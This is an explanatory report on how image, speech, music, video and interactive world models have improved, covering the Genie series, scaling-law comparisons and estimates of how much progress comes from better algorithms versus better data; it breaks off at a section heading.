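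Finally, newer models may use more compute for each picture. OpenAI charged $20 for 1,000 images with DALL-E 2 and charges about $211 with GPT Image 2.5 at its highest setting. Price is a poor guide to compute, and Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.6 scores within 47 points of the top model and costs $39 per 1,000 images. Still, the record-holders since April 2025 have mostly run at "high" or "max" settings, much as the leading language models now reason at length before they answer.

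### Speech and music: when listening tests stop helping

A speech synthesizer reads a given text aloud, while a speech language model continues a recording and so must generate the words as well as the voice. Speech synthesis progressed quickly. DeepMind presented WaveNet, which generated unusually natural speech, in 2016, and Google put a faster version into its voice assistant a year later. Music took longer. OpenAI's Jukebox produced songs with vocals in 2020 but needed about nine hours to generate each minute of audio, and song generators became widely used only with Suno and Udio in 2023 and 2024.

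Researchers usually judge speech synthesis by asking listeners to rate how natural isolated sentences sound, on a scale from 1 to 5. In 2017 Google's Tacotron 2 scored 4.53, while professional recordings of real people scored 4.58. Later systems therefore had only 0.05 points left to gain before matching the recordings. Models since then can copy a voice from a few seconds of audio and express emotion, but these ratings reflect almost none of that progress.

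Music has reached a similar point. In November 2025 the streaming service Deezer and the polling company Ipsos reported that 97% of 9,000 people failed to identify which of three tracks were AI-generated. A person who tossed a coin for each track would fail 87.5% of the time, so the listeners did no better than chance. A much better music model would get the same result, even if it wrote songs that people wanted to hear twice or sustained a theme for half an hour.

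### The slow curve for speech language models

For speech models, deciding what to say has proved much harder than sounding human. In *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models*, Cuervo and Marxer (2024) trained more than 50 models, ranging from 20 million to 823 million parameters, on recordings alone and compared them with Pythia, a family of text models. They converted the sound into tokens from a vocabulary of 500 and trained the models to predict the next token.

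Three tests measured what the models had learned about language. Each item paired a correct and an incorrect version of a passage, and the model scored a point if it gave the correct one a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. The incorrect version was an ungrammatical sentence in the grammar test and an ending that did not make sense in the story test. The topic test was easier because the wrong ending came from a different story.

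The loss followed a power law, and so did the test scores until they approached their ceilings. If a score is proportional to compute raised to the power g, ten times the compute multiplies the score by 10^g. For grammar, g was 0.066 in text and 0.021 in speech, so ten times the compute raised the text score by 16% and the speech score by 5%. Raising the speech score by 16% would take 10^(0.066/0.021), or about 1,400, times the compute.

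| Test | Exponent, text | Exponent, speech | Increase in speech compute that matches a tenfold increase in text compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.066 | 0.021 | about 1,400 times |
| Story ending | 0.046 | 0.017 | about 500 times |
| Topic | 0.039 | 0.025 | about 36 times |

Cuervo and Marxer summarize this as a need for up to three orders of magnitude more compute. By their own exponents, however, the gap widens with every further tenfold increase, so a hundredfold increase in compute for text would correspond to about a two-million-fold increase for speech. They also regard their extrapolations as optimistic, because improvement slows near the top of each test.

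Part of the reason is that each speech token carries little language. About a second of speech takes four text tokens, but these models used up to 25 speech tokens, many of which represent how a sound is made rather than which word it belongs to. The models could take in only about a dozen sentences at once. Packing the sound into fewer, larger tokens made the language scores worse, although it should have helped. Training on 72,000 hours of simple synthetic stories improved the story scores.

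### A better curve, borrowed from text

A year later, in *Scaling Analysis of Interleaved Speech-Text Language Models*, Maimon, Hassid and colleagues (2025) instead started from Qwen2.5, a family of text models that Alibaba had already trained, and mixed speech and text within the same sentence. A program finds when each word in a recording begins and ends. It keeps 30% of the words as sound, in stretches of about ten words, and replaces the rest with text. A sequence might begin with "the cat" as text and continue with the sound of "sat on the mat". To predict what comes next, the model has to relate the sounds to what it has already learned from text.

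The table compares their largest model with the best speech-only model of 2024 and a text model tested on written versions of the same tasks. The compute figures use the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

| | Speech only | Interleaved | Text only (Pythia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 823 million | 7.6 billion | 6.9 billion |
| Training tokens | 82 billion | 15 billion | 300 billion |
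| Training compute (operations) | 4 × 10^20 | 7 × 10^20 | 1.2 × 10^22 |
| Grammar | 61.3% | 59.8% | 80.0% |
| Topic | 78.0% | 88.3% | 97.5% |
| Story ending | 56.7% | 66.7% | 76.2% |

The interleaved model gained ten points on both story tests with less than twice the compute. Raising the story score from 56.7% to 66.7% on the speech-only curve would take roughly 14,000 times the compute. Grammar did not improve, so the new curve is better only for meaning.

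The best balance between model size and training data also changed. For a budget of 2 × 10^20 operations, the 2024 formula recommends a 463-million-parameter model and 72 billion tokens. Maimon and colleagues got their best result at that budget from a model with about 7 billion parameters and only 4.2 billion tokens. A larger text model already contains more knowledge, so it needs less speech data to use it. A weak text model adds little. When the researchers started from one with 125 million parameters, interleaving made the results worse at all but the largest budget, where it made little difference.

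These comparisons leave out the compute used to train the text model. Alibaba reported training Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens, or about 8 × 10^23 operations for the version used here, which is over a thousand times as much compute as the speech training used. With that included, the interleaved model used about 2,000 times the compute of the speech-only one. The 2024 exponents, extrapolated that far, would predict about 65% on the story test and 94% on the topic test. The actual scores were 66.7% and 88.3%, so by this rough estimate the advantage mostly disappears. The new curve is still a real improvement for developers, who can download the text model for free, but much of that improvement comes from compute that someone else used to train on text.

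*Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (Sternberg, Maimon and Adi, 2026) examined how the transfer works inside such models by identifying which tokens each layer favored while processing speech. In a model with 28 layers, the first few favored speech tokens, the long middle section favored text tokens, and the last few favored speech tokens again. After the spoken words "The capital of the United Kingdom is", the text token for "London" appeared in the middle layers, although the speech did not include that word.

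The researchers then removed text pretraining and interleaving one at a time. With both, the spoken word was among the ten highest-ranked tokens in at least one layer for 49% of words. Without interleaving the figure was 4%, and without text pretraining it was 2%. The model therefore seems to use what it learned from text only if it was also trained to connect text with sound.

Starting from a text model is not always best. In *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2026) wanted one model that could also reproduce voices and recording conditions, so they used 100 tokens per second of sound. At their largest scale, training from scratch worked better. They also found that the scaling exponent for data should be about 1.6 times the exponent for model size, whereas Maimon and colleagues had favored larger models. In one comparison, the extra acoustic detail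 lowered the grammar score from 58.6% to 50.9%, close to guessing. Which scaling curve is better depends on whether the developer cares more about the words or the sound.

*Scaling Properties of Continuous Diffusion Spoken Language Models* (Ramapuram, Dhekane and colleagues, 2026) found that replacing next-token prediction with diffusion did not fundamentally change the scaling trend for speech-only models. The team, at Apple, trained a diffusion model with 16 billion parameters on tens of millions of hours of conversation, without any text. It produced expressive speech in several languages but could not stay coherent for long. The team concluded that scaling speech-only models further was impractical without a new representation, a new kind of model or a move to text.

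Their measurements also show why listening tests are a poor way to measure this problem. Automatic scores for sound quality mostly levelled off near the values for real speech, while the measure of how closely generated sounds followed the patterns of real language kept improving with compute.

Combined models may run short of recordings before they run short of compute. The 7-billion-parameter model in *Latent Speech-Text Transformer* (2025) went through its speech data about six times in only half the training that the scaling law recommends.

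### Video

Meta's Make-A-Video and Google's Imagen Video appeared within a week of each other in autumn 2022. Imagen Video's clips lasted about five seconds, and neither company released its system to the public at the time. Runway opened a video generator to everyone in June 2023, but yenchenlin.me's *Video Generation Models Explosion 2024* (2025) identifies 2024 as the year the field took off and credits OpenAI's Sora with starting the surge. Wide use therefore came about two years after Meta and Google first showed their systems, a slightly longer delay than for images.

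OpenAI previewed Sora in February 2024 with clips of up to a minute. Its report *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) contains the best-known evidence that video improves with scale. The report compares clips generated from the same prompt and starting noise at three levels of training compute. Factorial Funds' *Under The Hood* gives these levels as a base amount, four times that amount and 32 times that amount. OpenAI concluded that quality "improves markedly" with compute.

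The comparison supports little beyond that conclusion. It has only three points and no numerical measure of quality, so it cannot show whether the gain from 4 to 32 times the base compute was larger or smaller than the gain from 1 to 4 times. OpenAI did not disclose the base amount. It also described the clips as samples taken "as training progresses", so they may show one model at three stages rather than three models of different sizes, and almost any network improves greatly early in training.

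Sora differed from earlier systems in more than compute. It cut compressed video into small blocks spanning space and time and processed them with a transformer. It trained on videos in their original aspect ratios, which improved the framing, and on detailed captions like those OpenAI had introduced with DALL-E 3. A GPT model expanded users' prompts. OpenAI published no test that removed these changes one by one, so it is unclear how much of the advance came from compute.

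Google's Veo 3 added matching sound, including speech, in May 2025, and people made more than 40 million videos with it in about seven weeks. OpenAI released Sora 2, also with sound, that September, and promoted its more believable physics. In *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, an interview by Sequoia Capital, an OpenAI investor, the developers say objects stay consistent because the model uses tokens that span space and time. But the first Sora used the same kind of token, so this does not explain why Sora 2 was better.

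The maximum length of a single video clip has hardly changed since the preview. The Sora that OpenAI released in December 2024 made clips of up to 20 seconds, and Veo 3 made eight-second ones. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0, from February 2026, goes up to 20 seconds, according to The Keyword's *OpenAI shuts down Sora, killing Disney deal* (2026). The computation that longer clips need is a likely reason. When a network compares every block of a video with every other block, doubling the length quadruples the number of comparisons. Developers had reason to use their compute for sound and picture quality and let users join short clips together, so this plateau may reflect a product choice more than a limit of the models.

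Sora's closure had little to do with the quality of its videos. Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs* (2026) reports that the app reached 100,000 downloads on its first day and later passed a million, but had fallen out of the top 100 on Apple's US store by January 2026. OpenAI was still improving the service on March 12, when it added longer clips and higher resolution for developers, according to the company change log cited by TechInformed (2026). It announced the closure twelve days later. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributes the decision to a narrower focus and to Sora's heavy use of compute during a general shortage. The app and website closed on April 26, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* set September 24 as the last day for developers.

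Seedance 2.0 and Google's Veo 3.1 were among the leading video generators that remained. OpenAI added short GIF animations to its image tool in November 2026. It also kept the Sora research team, which a spokesperson told Engadget would continue "world simulation research to advance robotics" (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, 2026). *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (Yue, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also links the two fields, describing video generators as an early stage of world models.

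| | Images | Speech and music | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early preview | DALL-E, January 2021 | WaveNet for speech, 2016; Jukebox for songs, 2020 | Make-A-Video and Imagen Video, autumn 2022 |
| Time to wide use | About 20 months | About a year for synthesized speech; about four years for songs | About two years |
| Where gains slowed | Human-preference ratings, during 2024 | Listening tests, near the level of real recordings; language skill in speech-only models, which rises slowly with compute | Length of a single clip, since 2024; no clear slowdown in quality |
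| What restarted them | Joining image models to stronger language models, along with better captions and post-training | For language skill, starting from a text model and interleaving; listening tests have no room left | Nothing yet for length; quality rose with compute, better captions and new designs together |

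## How fast have interactive world models improved?

Between February 2024 and August 2025, Google DeepMind's Genie world models went from thumbnail-sized frames at about one a second to 720p video (1,280 by 720 pixels) at 24 frames a second. Genie 4, announced in October 2026, has the same resolution and frame rate as the model before it. Its main additions are sound and the ability to act out a planned series of events. Its worlds last longer by some comparisons of published figures but not by others.

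### Single games first

In *World Models* (2018), an early example, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained small networks on 10,000 recordings of random play from each of two simple games. The networks learned to compress each 64-by-64-pixel frame and predict the next one. A separate program then learned to dodge fireballs entirely inside the networks' imitation of one of the games, DOOM. It survived about 1,100 time steps in the real game, where 750 counted as solving it. When Ha and Schmidhuber made the imitation too predictable, the program learned tricks that worked only there, and survived 2,086 steps in the imitation but 193 in the real game.

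Three playable imitations of video games appeared within about three months in 2024. In August, GameNGen simulated DOOM at 320 by 240 pixels and 20 frames a second. DIAMOND, a model first built for Atari games, followed in October with a version that imitated one map of the shooter Counter-Strike. That version learned from 87 hours of footage and ran at about 10 frames a second on a home graphics card. At the end of October, the companies Decart and Etched released Oasis, an imitation of Minecraft that anyone could try on the web.

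Whenever the player looked straight up at the sky or down at the ground, Oasis replaced the surroundings with new ones, as Willison (2024) noted in *Genie 2*. This was probably because the short history the model worked from soon contained only sky or ground.

### The Genie series

The first Genie, which Jake Bruce, Michael Dennis and colleagues presented in February 2024, was slower than any of these but much less tied to one game. It had 11 billion parameters and learned from 30,000 hours of internet videos of two-dimensional platform games. The videos didn't record which buttons players had pressed, so the model learned to infer eight kinds of action from how frames changed. It could turn a sketch or a photograph into a playable scene that ran at about one frame a second.

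Genie 2 followed in December with three-dimensional worlds controlled by keyboard and mouse. Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues (2024) said in *Genie 2* that its worlds stayed consistent for up to a minute, though most of their examples lasted 10 to 20 seconds. The examples came from the full model, which did not run in real time. A faster version did, but with lower picture quality. Reports of the resolution differ. The Decoder, a technology news site, gave it as 720p, while Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state* and Wikipedia's article *Genie (world model)* give 360p, the figure used in the table.

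In August 2025, Genie 3 became the first of the series to run in real time at full quality. Users could also type instructions during play, such as to change the weather. DeepMind at first gave access to only a few academics and creators. In January 2026, Google opened Project Genie, a web app running Genie 3, to its AI Ultra subscribers in the United States. Public access came 23 months after the first Genie. That delay is similar to those for images and video, though a prototype limited to subscribers does not amount to wide use.

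Google announced Genie 4 on October 27, 2026. It is the company's first real-time world model with sound, according to *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026), and was at first open only to selected testers. *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) announced its release to subscribers on November 18. Developers got access a day later, according to *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API* (Google, 2026).

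| | Genie 1 | Genie 2 | Genie 3 | Project Genie | Genie 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | February 2024 | December 2024 | August 2025 | January 2026 | October 2026 |
| Resolution | 160 × 90 | 360p (disputed) | 720p | 720p | 720p |
| Frames per second | About 1 | Not published | 24 | About 24 | 24 |
| Session length, by DeepMind's account | Not published | Up to 1 minute, mostly 10–20 seconds | A few minutes | Runs Genie 3 | About 1 minute |
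| Visual memory | At most 1.6 seconds of play | About 10 seconds | Up to 1 minute | Runs Genie 3 | Not published |
| Product time limit | No product | No product | No public product | 60 seconds; 3 minutes since November 2026 | 2 minutes |
| Inputs | Image; eight learned actions | Image; keyboard and mouse | Text; navigation controls; typed events | Text or image; navigation controls | Text or image; keyboard and mouse; typed changes |
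| Sound | No | No | No | No | Stereo, including speech |

Two of the memory figures warrant some caution. Genie 1 could remember only its last 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds of play at the 10 frames a second of its training videos. The ten-second figure for Genie 2 comes from the Wikipedia article, and DeepMind's announcement gives no number.

### Did Genie 4 double the length of a session?

Press reports said that Genie 4 had doubled its predecessor's one minute to two, but they differed on what the figure measured. gen-ai.news' *Google’s Genie 4 world model adds audio, more realistic worlds* (2026) gives it as the time a scene stays consistent, while the same site's *Google’s next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences* (2026) gives it as the maximum length of an experience. Neither is the same as visual memory, which is how long a model can correctly redraw something that has left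 the view.

Suppose a user walks down a street for three minutes without looking back. A model with one minute of visual memory can make the whole walk look right. But if the user then returns to the first house, the model has to invent it again, perhaps with a different door. A session can therefore stay mostly coherent for longer than the model's memory lasts. A product's time limit is a separate figure, since the company chooses it and may consider cost as much as quality.

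Parker-Holder and Fruchter reported memory and interaction length separately for Genie 3. Its environments remained "largely consistent for several minutes", its visual memory reached back as far as one minute, and it could support a few minutes of continuous interaction. The one-minute session limit therefore came from Project Genie, as Rivas, Breece and Chambers (2026) explained in *Project Genie*, and not from Genie 3 itself. The two minutes match the 120-second cap that Google sets for developers who use Genie 4, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌向开发者开放世界模型Genie 4* (2026), a Chinese news report. The doubling from one minute to two most likely compares one public limit with another.

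DeepMind's own pages suggest that continuous interaction time has decreased. The company gives "around a minute" for its new model, *Genie 4*, compared with a few minutes for Genie 3. The new figure may be cautious. 凤凰网 reports that Google tells developers in its documentation that visual coherence and object permanence are best in the first 45 to 90 seconds.

*Google DeepMind releases Genie 4 world model to AI Ultra subscribers* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that Google raised Genie 3's session limit from 60 seconds to three minutes in the same week that Genie 4 opened to subscribers. Genie 3 now allows longer sessions than Genie 4. This is weak evidence that Genie 3 improved, because Google has not reported any change to its memory and may only have become willing to run it for longer.

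### How Genie 4 works with Gemini

Genie 4 generates the frames, and models from Google's Gemini family help determine what happens in them. Google DeepMind says Gemini Omni, which generates video, grounds the simulation in how the real world looks and behaves. Other Gemini models do the reasoning that helps keep a scene coherent.

Popular AI (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*, describes the second role in more detail. A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, processes the frames as they arrive, plans the next steps, and checks whether each step has happened. For example, if a user types that a magician makes a peacock vanish, the planner might split this into closing the box, waving the wand, and opening the box again, and delay the last step until the wand has moved. In a robotics experiment, a larger model, Gemini 4 Argon, plans a task and passes the steps to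 Genie 4 as text captions while the simulation runs.

The response times fit this division. 凤凰网 reports a delay of 0.2 to 0.5 seconds for key presses on a fast connection and one to two seconds for typed changes. A language model would have time to interpret a typed request but probably not to approve every turn of the camera. At 24 frames a second, 5 to 12 frames appear before the picture reacts to a key press, so the frame rate measures smoothness more than responsiveness.

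A planner can help with hidden state that a written plan records, such as whether the peacock should still be inside a closed box. It is less likely to help with the shape of a tower that the user saw a minute ago, unless that shape was written down. Genie 4 still generates its frames from a rolling window of recent history and builds no lasting three-dimensional model of the place. Nobody can reopen a session after it ends.

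This resembles what happened to image generators in 2025, when developers combined them with stronger language models. But DeepMind has not published the same scenes generated with and without Gemini's guidance, so outsiders cannot tell how much of Genie 4's improvement comes from the planner and how much from a better generator.

### Faults that DeepMind admits

Google DeepMind acknowledges that visual details and objects in Genie 4 can drift, more noticeably in longer sessions, after several complicated edits, and when the user moves around. Its sound is sometimes inaccurate. The model also has trouble simulating several independent characters or users at once, reproducing real places exactly, and drawing legible text that the prompt did not supply.

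Four of the five faults that Parker-Holder and Fruchter listed for Genie 3 are still on this list. The fifth was the narrow range of actions that a user or agent could perform directly. Such a list doesn't show how often each fault occurs, so the four that remain may not be as bad as before.

Viewers found drift in the launch videos. Popular AI collected several of their comments, including one about a castle tower that changes from square to round within about eleven seconds and another about a motorcyclist who gains a helmet although the prompt said he wore none. DeepMind shortened the recordings, so the eleven seconds may represent a longer stretch of play. DeepMind also chose which clips to show, so such changes probably happen more often than the clips suggest.

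### Rivals with different designs

A world model can stay coherent for longer if it covers a narrower range of places. In May 2025, over two months before Genie 3, the Californian startup Odyssey released a web demonstration that streamed video at up to 30 frames a second and stayed coherent for five minutes or more. Odyssey had trained its model further on a small set of places that it had filmed densely, and acknowledged that this gave up some generality for stability. The Rocket League model also stayed stable for five minutes, but it only had to generate three arenas. Genie 3's few minutes are therefore a bigger achievement than they look, because its users could ask for almost any place.

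World Labs, co-founded by computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, avoided the problem of visual memory. Its product Marble, which became generally available in November 2025, turns text, pictures or video into a three-dimensional scene, stored as a cloud of colored, partly transparent blobs called Gaussian splats. Ordinary graphics software then draws the view from wherever the user stands. The house at the start of the street is the same after an hour because its position and color are stored in a file. But Marble's scenes were largely static at its release. By the definition used here, Marble is not a generative world model, since it does not generate each new view in response to an action. Parker-Holder and Fruchter argue that Genie 3's worlds are more dynamic than stored 3D scenes because the model creates them frame by frame.

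LingBot-World is closer to Genie in design, and anyone can download it. Robbyant, a robotics company within China's Ant Group, built it on an open video generator from Alibaba and released it in January 2026. It produces 16 frames a second with a delay of under one second. In its developers' own examples, landmarks keep their structure after up to 60 seconds out of view. If those examples are typical, an open model matched Genie 3's stated memory in less than six months, though at a lower frame rate. However, no common test covers both models.

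In *Like 2021 with LLMs*, members of the Genie team told the German technology site heise that, compared with language models, "we are in 2021". That would put world models a year after GPT-3 and a year before ChatGPT. They also said that companies build such different things under the name "world model" that direct comparison is hardly possible, so the date is an informed impression rather than a measurement.

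### Is the pace slowing?

The intervals between the four Genie models were 9.4, 8.0 and 14.7 months. The table below converts each change into a steady monthly rate. If a quantity grows by a factor F over m months, the monthly factor is F^(1/m). For example, the number of pixels grew by a factor of 16 from Genie 1 to Genie 2, and 16^(1/9.4) is about 1.34, or 34% a month. The rates for session length are based on one minute for "up to a minute" and three minutes for "a few minutes".

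| Measure | Genie 1 to 2 | Genie 2 to 3 | Genie 3 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels per frame | 16 times, 34% a month | 4 times, 19% a month | No change |
| Visual memory | About 6 times, 22% a month | About 6 times, 25% a month | Unknown |
| Session length, by DeepMind's account | Unknown | 3 times, 15% a month | One-third, −7% a month |

The frame rate increased 24-fold between the first and third Genie models, or about 20% a month over 17 months, and then stayed the same. That exaggerates how fast the field improved, because GameNGen had reached 20 frames a second, for one game, a year before Genie 3.

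Resolution is the only measure with a value for every model. Its monthly growth rate fell from 34% to 19% and then to zero, but the first two rates depend on the disputed resolution of Genie 2. In absolute terms, growth rose from about 23,000 pixels a month in the first interval to 86,000 in the second. The zero is stronger evidence of a slowdown, although 720p at 24 frames a second is already adequate for many uses. DeepMind may have used its extra computing power to improve picture quality instead of resolution, much as video developers used theirs to improve sound and picture quality while clips stayed short.

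Session length is an even less reliable measure. It fell by about 7% a month from Genie 3 to Genie 4 according to DeepMind's descriptions of the models, but rose by about 7% a month according to the public limits, which went from 60 seconds in January 2026 to 120 seconds in November. The earlier gain, from Genie 2 to Genie 3, depends just as much on which figures are used. It was about 15% a month measured from Genie 2's one-minute maximum, but about 36% measured from the 10 to 20 seconds that most Genie 2 examples lasted.

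Visual memory would be the most informative of these, because a company can't lengthen it just by changing a setting in its product. According to rather uncertain figures, it grew at a steady rate through Genie 3, but DeepMind has published no figure for Genie 4. If memory had kept growing at 25% a month, it would have reached about 27 minutes by October 2026. A memory that long is very unlikely given the drift that DeepMind admits, and users couldn't observe it anyway because Genie 4's sessions end after two minutes.

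Many of the largest gains were new capabilities, which can't be expressed as a monthly rate. Genie 2 added a third dimension, Genie 3 added real-time play and typed events, and Genie 4 added sound, speaking characters and planned sequences. There is no sensible way to measure whether sound was a bigger step than a third dimension. Google also says Genie 4's physics and visuals are its best yet. The launch videos may well support this, but Popular AI points out that Google published no repeatable physics test.

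The published lengths and sizes have grown little since August 2025, while world models have kept gaining new abilities. Four releases from one company are too few to tell whether this is a plateau. They give at most three rates of change, and comparing those rates requires the same measurement each time, but DeepMind changed what it reported, what it released and who could use it. The almost 15-month gap before Genie 4 could mean that progress had become harder, or that the team waited until sound and the connection to Gemini were ready.

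A fixed test would be more useful for measuring improvement than a fifth release. Popular AI suggests putting an object behind a wall, walking away, and returning to see whether it is still there and unchanged. Repeating this many times with absences of 10, 30 and 60 seconds would give a success rate for each. Genie 3 and Genie 4 are now available in Project Genie, so a subscriber could compare them without waiting for DeepMind to publish a comparison.

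## How much of the gain comes from new methods?

According to the best-known estimate, scaling produced 60–95% of the gains in language models between 2012 and 2023, and better methods produced 5–40%. Later experiments suggest that much of the gain from methods came from cleaner training text, or from a couple of inventions whose advantage grew as companies used more compute. Nobody appears to have published a similar breakdown for world models, though it is fairly clear which methods made them fast and stable enough to play.

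### Measuring a method in units of compute

A compute multiplier of ten means that a new method reaches the same loss as the old one with a tenth of the compute, such as 10^20 operations instead of 10^21. With 10^21 operations, the new method will match the old one at 10^22 only if the multiplier is still ten at that larger scale.

Whether it is depends on the two scaling curves. Assume that both methods approach the same irreducible loss, and that the reducible loss is A x^(-a) for the old method and B x^(-b) for the new one. Setting these equal and solving for the old method's compute gives:

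multiplier = (A/B)^(1/a) × x^(b/a − 1)

Here x is the new method's compute. If the exponents a and b are equal, the last term is 1 and the multiplier is the same at every scale. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) makes this assumption when it compares two network designs. If b is larger than a, the multiplier grows with compute, and a test on small models understates the method's gain at larger scales. A method that is better at large scale can even lose a small test. One researcher gave a miniature vision transformer the same compute as a digit-reading network from 1989, and the transformer did poorly, although large transformers later did very well with images.

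Some developers therefore test each change at several model sizes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a "ladder" of increasingly large models. The team accepts a change only if it reliably saves compute across the ladder without making training unstable or lowering other test scores. It also restricts the data for the smaller models, because some changes help only while fresh text is plentiful, and the final run may not have enough.

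*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) shows that the choice of target accuracy also matters, and could change one earlier estimate of yearly progress by about a factor of ten. New methods look unimportant if the target is easy enough for old networks to reach with a little more compute, but they get nearly all the credit if it is so hard that old networks never reach it.

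### The starting estimate for language models

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gathered published results for over 400 models, of which 231 had enough information to use. All had scores for predicting text from Wikipedia or from an older collection called Penn Treebank. The researchers added publication date to a scaling law for model size and data. In their formula, each later year of publication has the same effect as increasing the model's size and data by a fixed percentage.

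"Methods" in this approach means any improvement over time that size and data do not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity, as the growth left over after accounting for labor and capital.

Ho and colleagues found that the compute a model needs to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. From 2014 to 2023, this reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 22,000, while actual training compute grew about a million-fold.

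The credit for lower loss was divided between scaling and methods using Shapley values, a technique from game theory. The gain from a better method depends on whether the model already has more compute, and vice versa, so the technique averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. This produced the ranges of 60–95% for scaling and 5–40% for methods. The share from methods shrank over time, from about 41% of the improvement between a 2012 network and a 2016 one to 13% of the improvement between a 2018 transformer and DeepMind's Gopher in 2021.

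The factor of 22,000 is an extrapolation, and Ho and colleagues did not see a gain half that large between any two models in their data. Epoch AI's later review, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives the study's rate, after an update to the data, as 3 times a year with an interval from 1.5 to 64. The formula also assumes every company has equally good methods on a given date, which is clearly false. One critic calculated that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

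Other estimates of the speed are closer together than these intervals suggest. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three halving times of 6, 7½ and 8 months, but the six-month figure comes from a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

### Two changes explain most of the total

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace the factor of 22,000 to individual inventions. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much extra compute the model needed. Most of the newer components cut compute by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch from the LSTM (the leading kind of language network before the transformer) to the transformer, cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7,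 so the improvements partly overlap.

Adding other researchers' estimates for better data, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts networks (which use only part of the network for each token) raises the total to about 76 times. That still leaves a gap of about 290 times.

Most of the gap closed when the researchers accounted for how the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with scale. They trained both kinds of model with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters and found a scaling exponent of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers. By the formula above, each tenfold increase in compute makes the transformer's multiplier about 2.4 times larger. In the experiments, the multiplier rose from 7.9 at a high loss to 29 at a lower one. A transformer without the refinements developers have added since 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, so those refinements barely changed the exponent.

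The Chinchilla correction is the other change that matters more at larger scale, because following the earlier advice wasted more compute as budgets grew.

When the estimates are extrapolated to a typical large training run of 2023 (1.3 × 10^22 operations), the switch from LSTMs to transformers gives a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla correction a 3.7-fold gain and everything else a 2.6-fold gain. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,360-fold. The first two, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

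The extrapolation extends about five powers of ten beyond the experiments. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% either way, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. A cruder version of the same check gave a range of 17 to 2.16 million. LSTMs might also scale better than this if anyone tuned them as carefully as transformers. The finding that the two changes accounted for most of the progress is more certain than the total, because it held in every version of the calculation.

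This result conflicts with Ho and colleagues' earlier estimate of the transformer's multiplier, which was only 7.2, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. Their formula assumed that the transformer lowers the loss by the same proportion at every scale, so they may have attributed part of its growing advantage to the passage of time.

These figures come from a 2026 revision, which lowered some of the originals. The transformer's multiplier at 2017 compute levels, for example, fell from about 91 to 77. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the original figures to estimate that methods improved efficiency 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as training budgets grew, but would have improved it only 155-fold if training runs had stayed at 10^18 operations. Forethought also argues that mixture-of-experts networks should count as scale-dependent. Gundlach and colleagues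 assume a multiplier of 2 for these networks, but two separate studies estimate it at 7 and 20, and in both it rises with compute.

If multipliers grow with scale, the measured pace of invention depends on which older method is used as the baseline. Suppose a company trains ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers and invents nothing new. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its methods appear to improve by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but show no improvement over time when compared with ordinary transformers, because that advantage stays at a factor of two.

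### Better training text

Ho and colleagues could not separate the effects of better methods and better data, because both let a model reach the same loss with less text. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data accounted for more of the gain. Developers used to train on lightly cleaned web pages. They now filter the pages heavily, choose the mixture of training data carefully and add text written by other models.

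Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this directly. They chose one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models using the combinations. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The earliest collection was OpenWebText, which contains pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the latest was UltraFineWeb, whose makers trained a program to pick out text that improves models. Losses on different collections are not comparable, so Patel and Han compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

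At 10^19 operations, six years of better data gave a 12.0-fold gain, and six years of better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. Because the two overlapped, the combined gain was about 15-fold over the whole period, or 1.57 times a year, rather than the 44-fold that multiplying them would give.

These models were tiny by current standards, and Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large ones. Bad text takes up capacity that a small model needs, but a large model has room for nearly everything. Strict filtering may also leave a large model so little text that it has to train on the same pages dozens of times. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helps less as compute grows, until it is better not to filter. Recipes may matter more at large scale, since many refinements are meant to prevent failures that rarely happen in small training runs. The experiment is good evidence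 about small models, but it doesn't settle how much data and recipes each contribute in the largest ones.

Data from other models also makes it harder to count the compute behind a model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of a larger model's ability with 3% of the training compute. Whoever trains the small model does use less compute, but the 3% leaves out the compute used to train the larger one, much as the figures for speech models leave out the text model they start from.

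### What it costs to find a method

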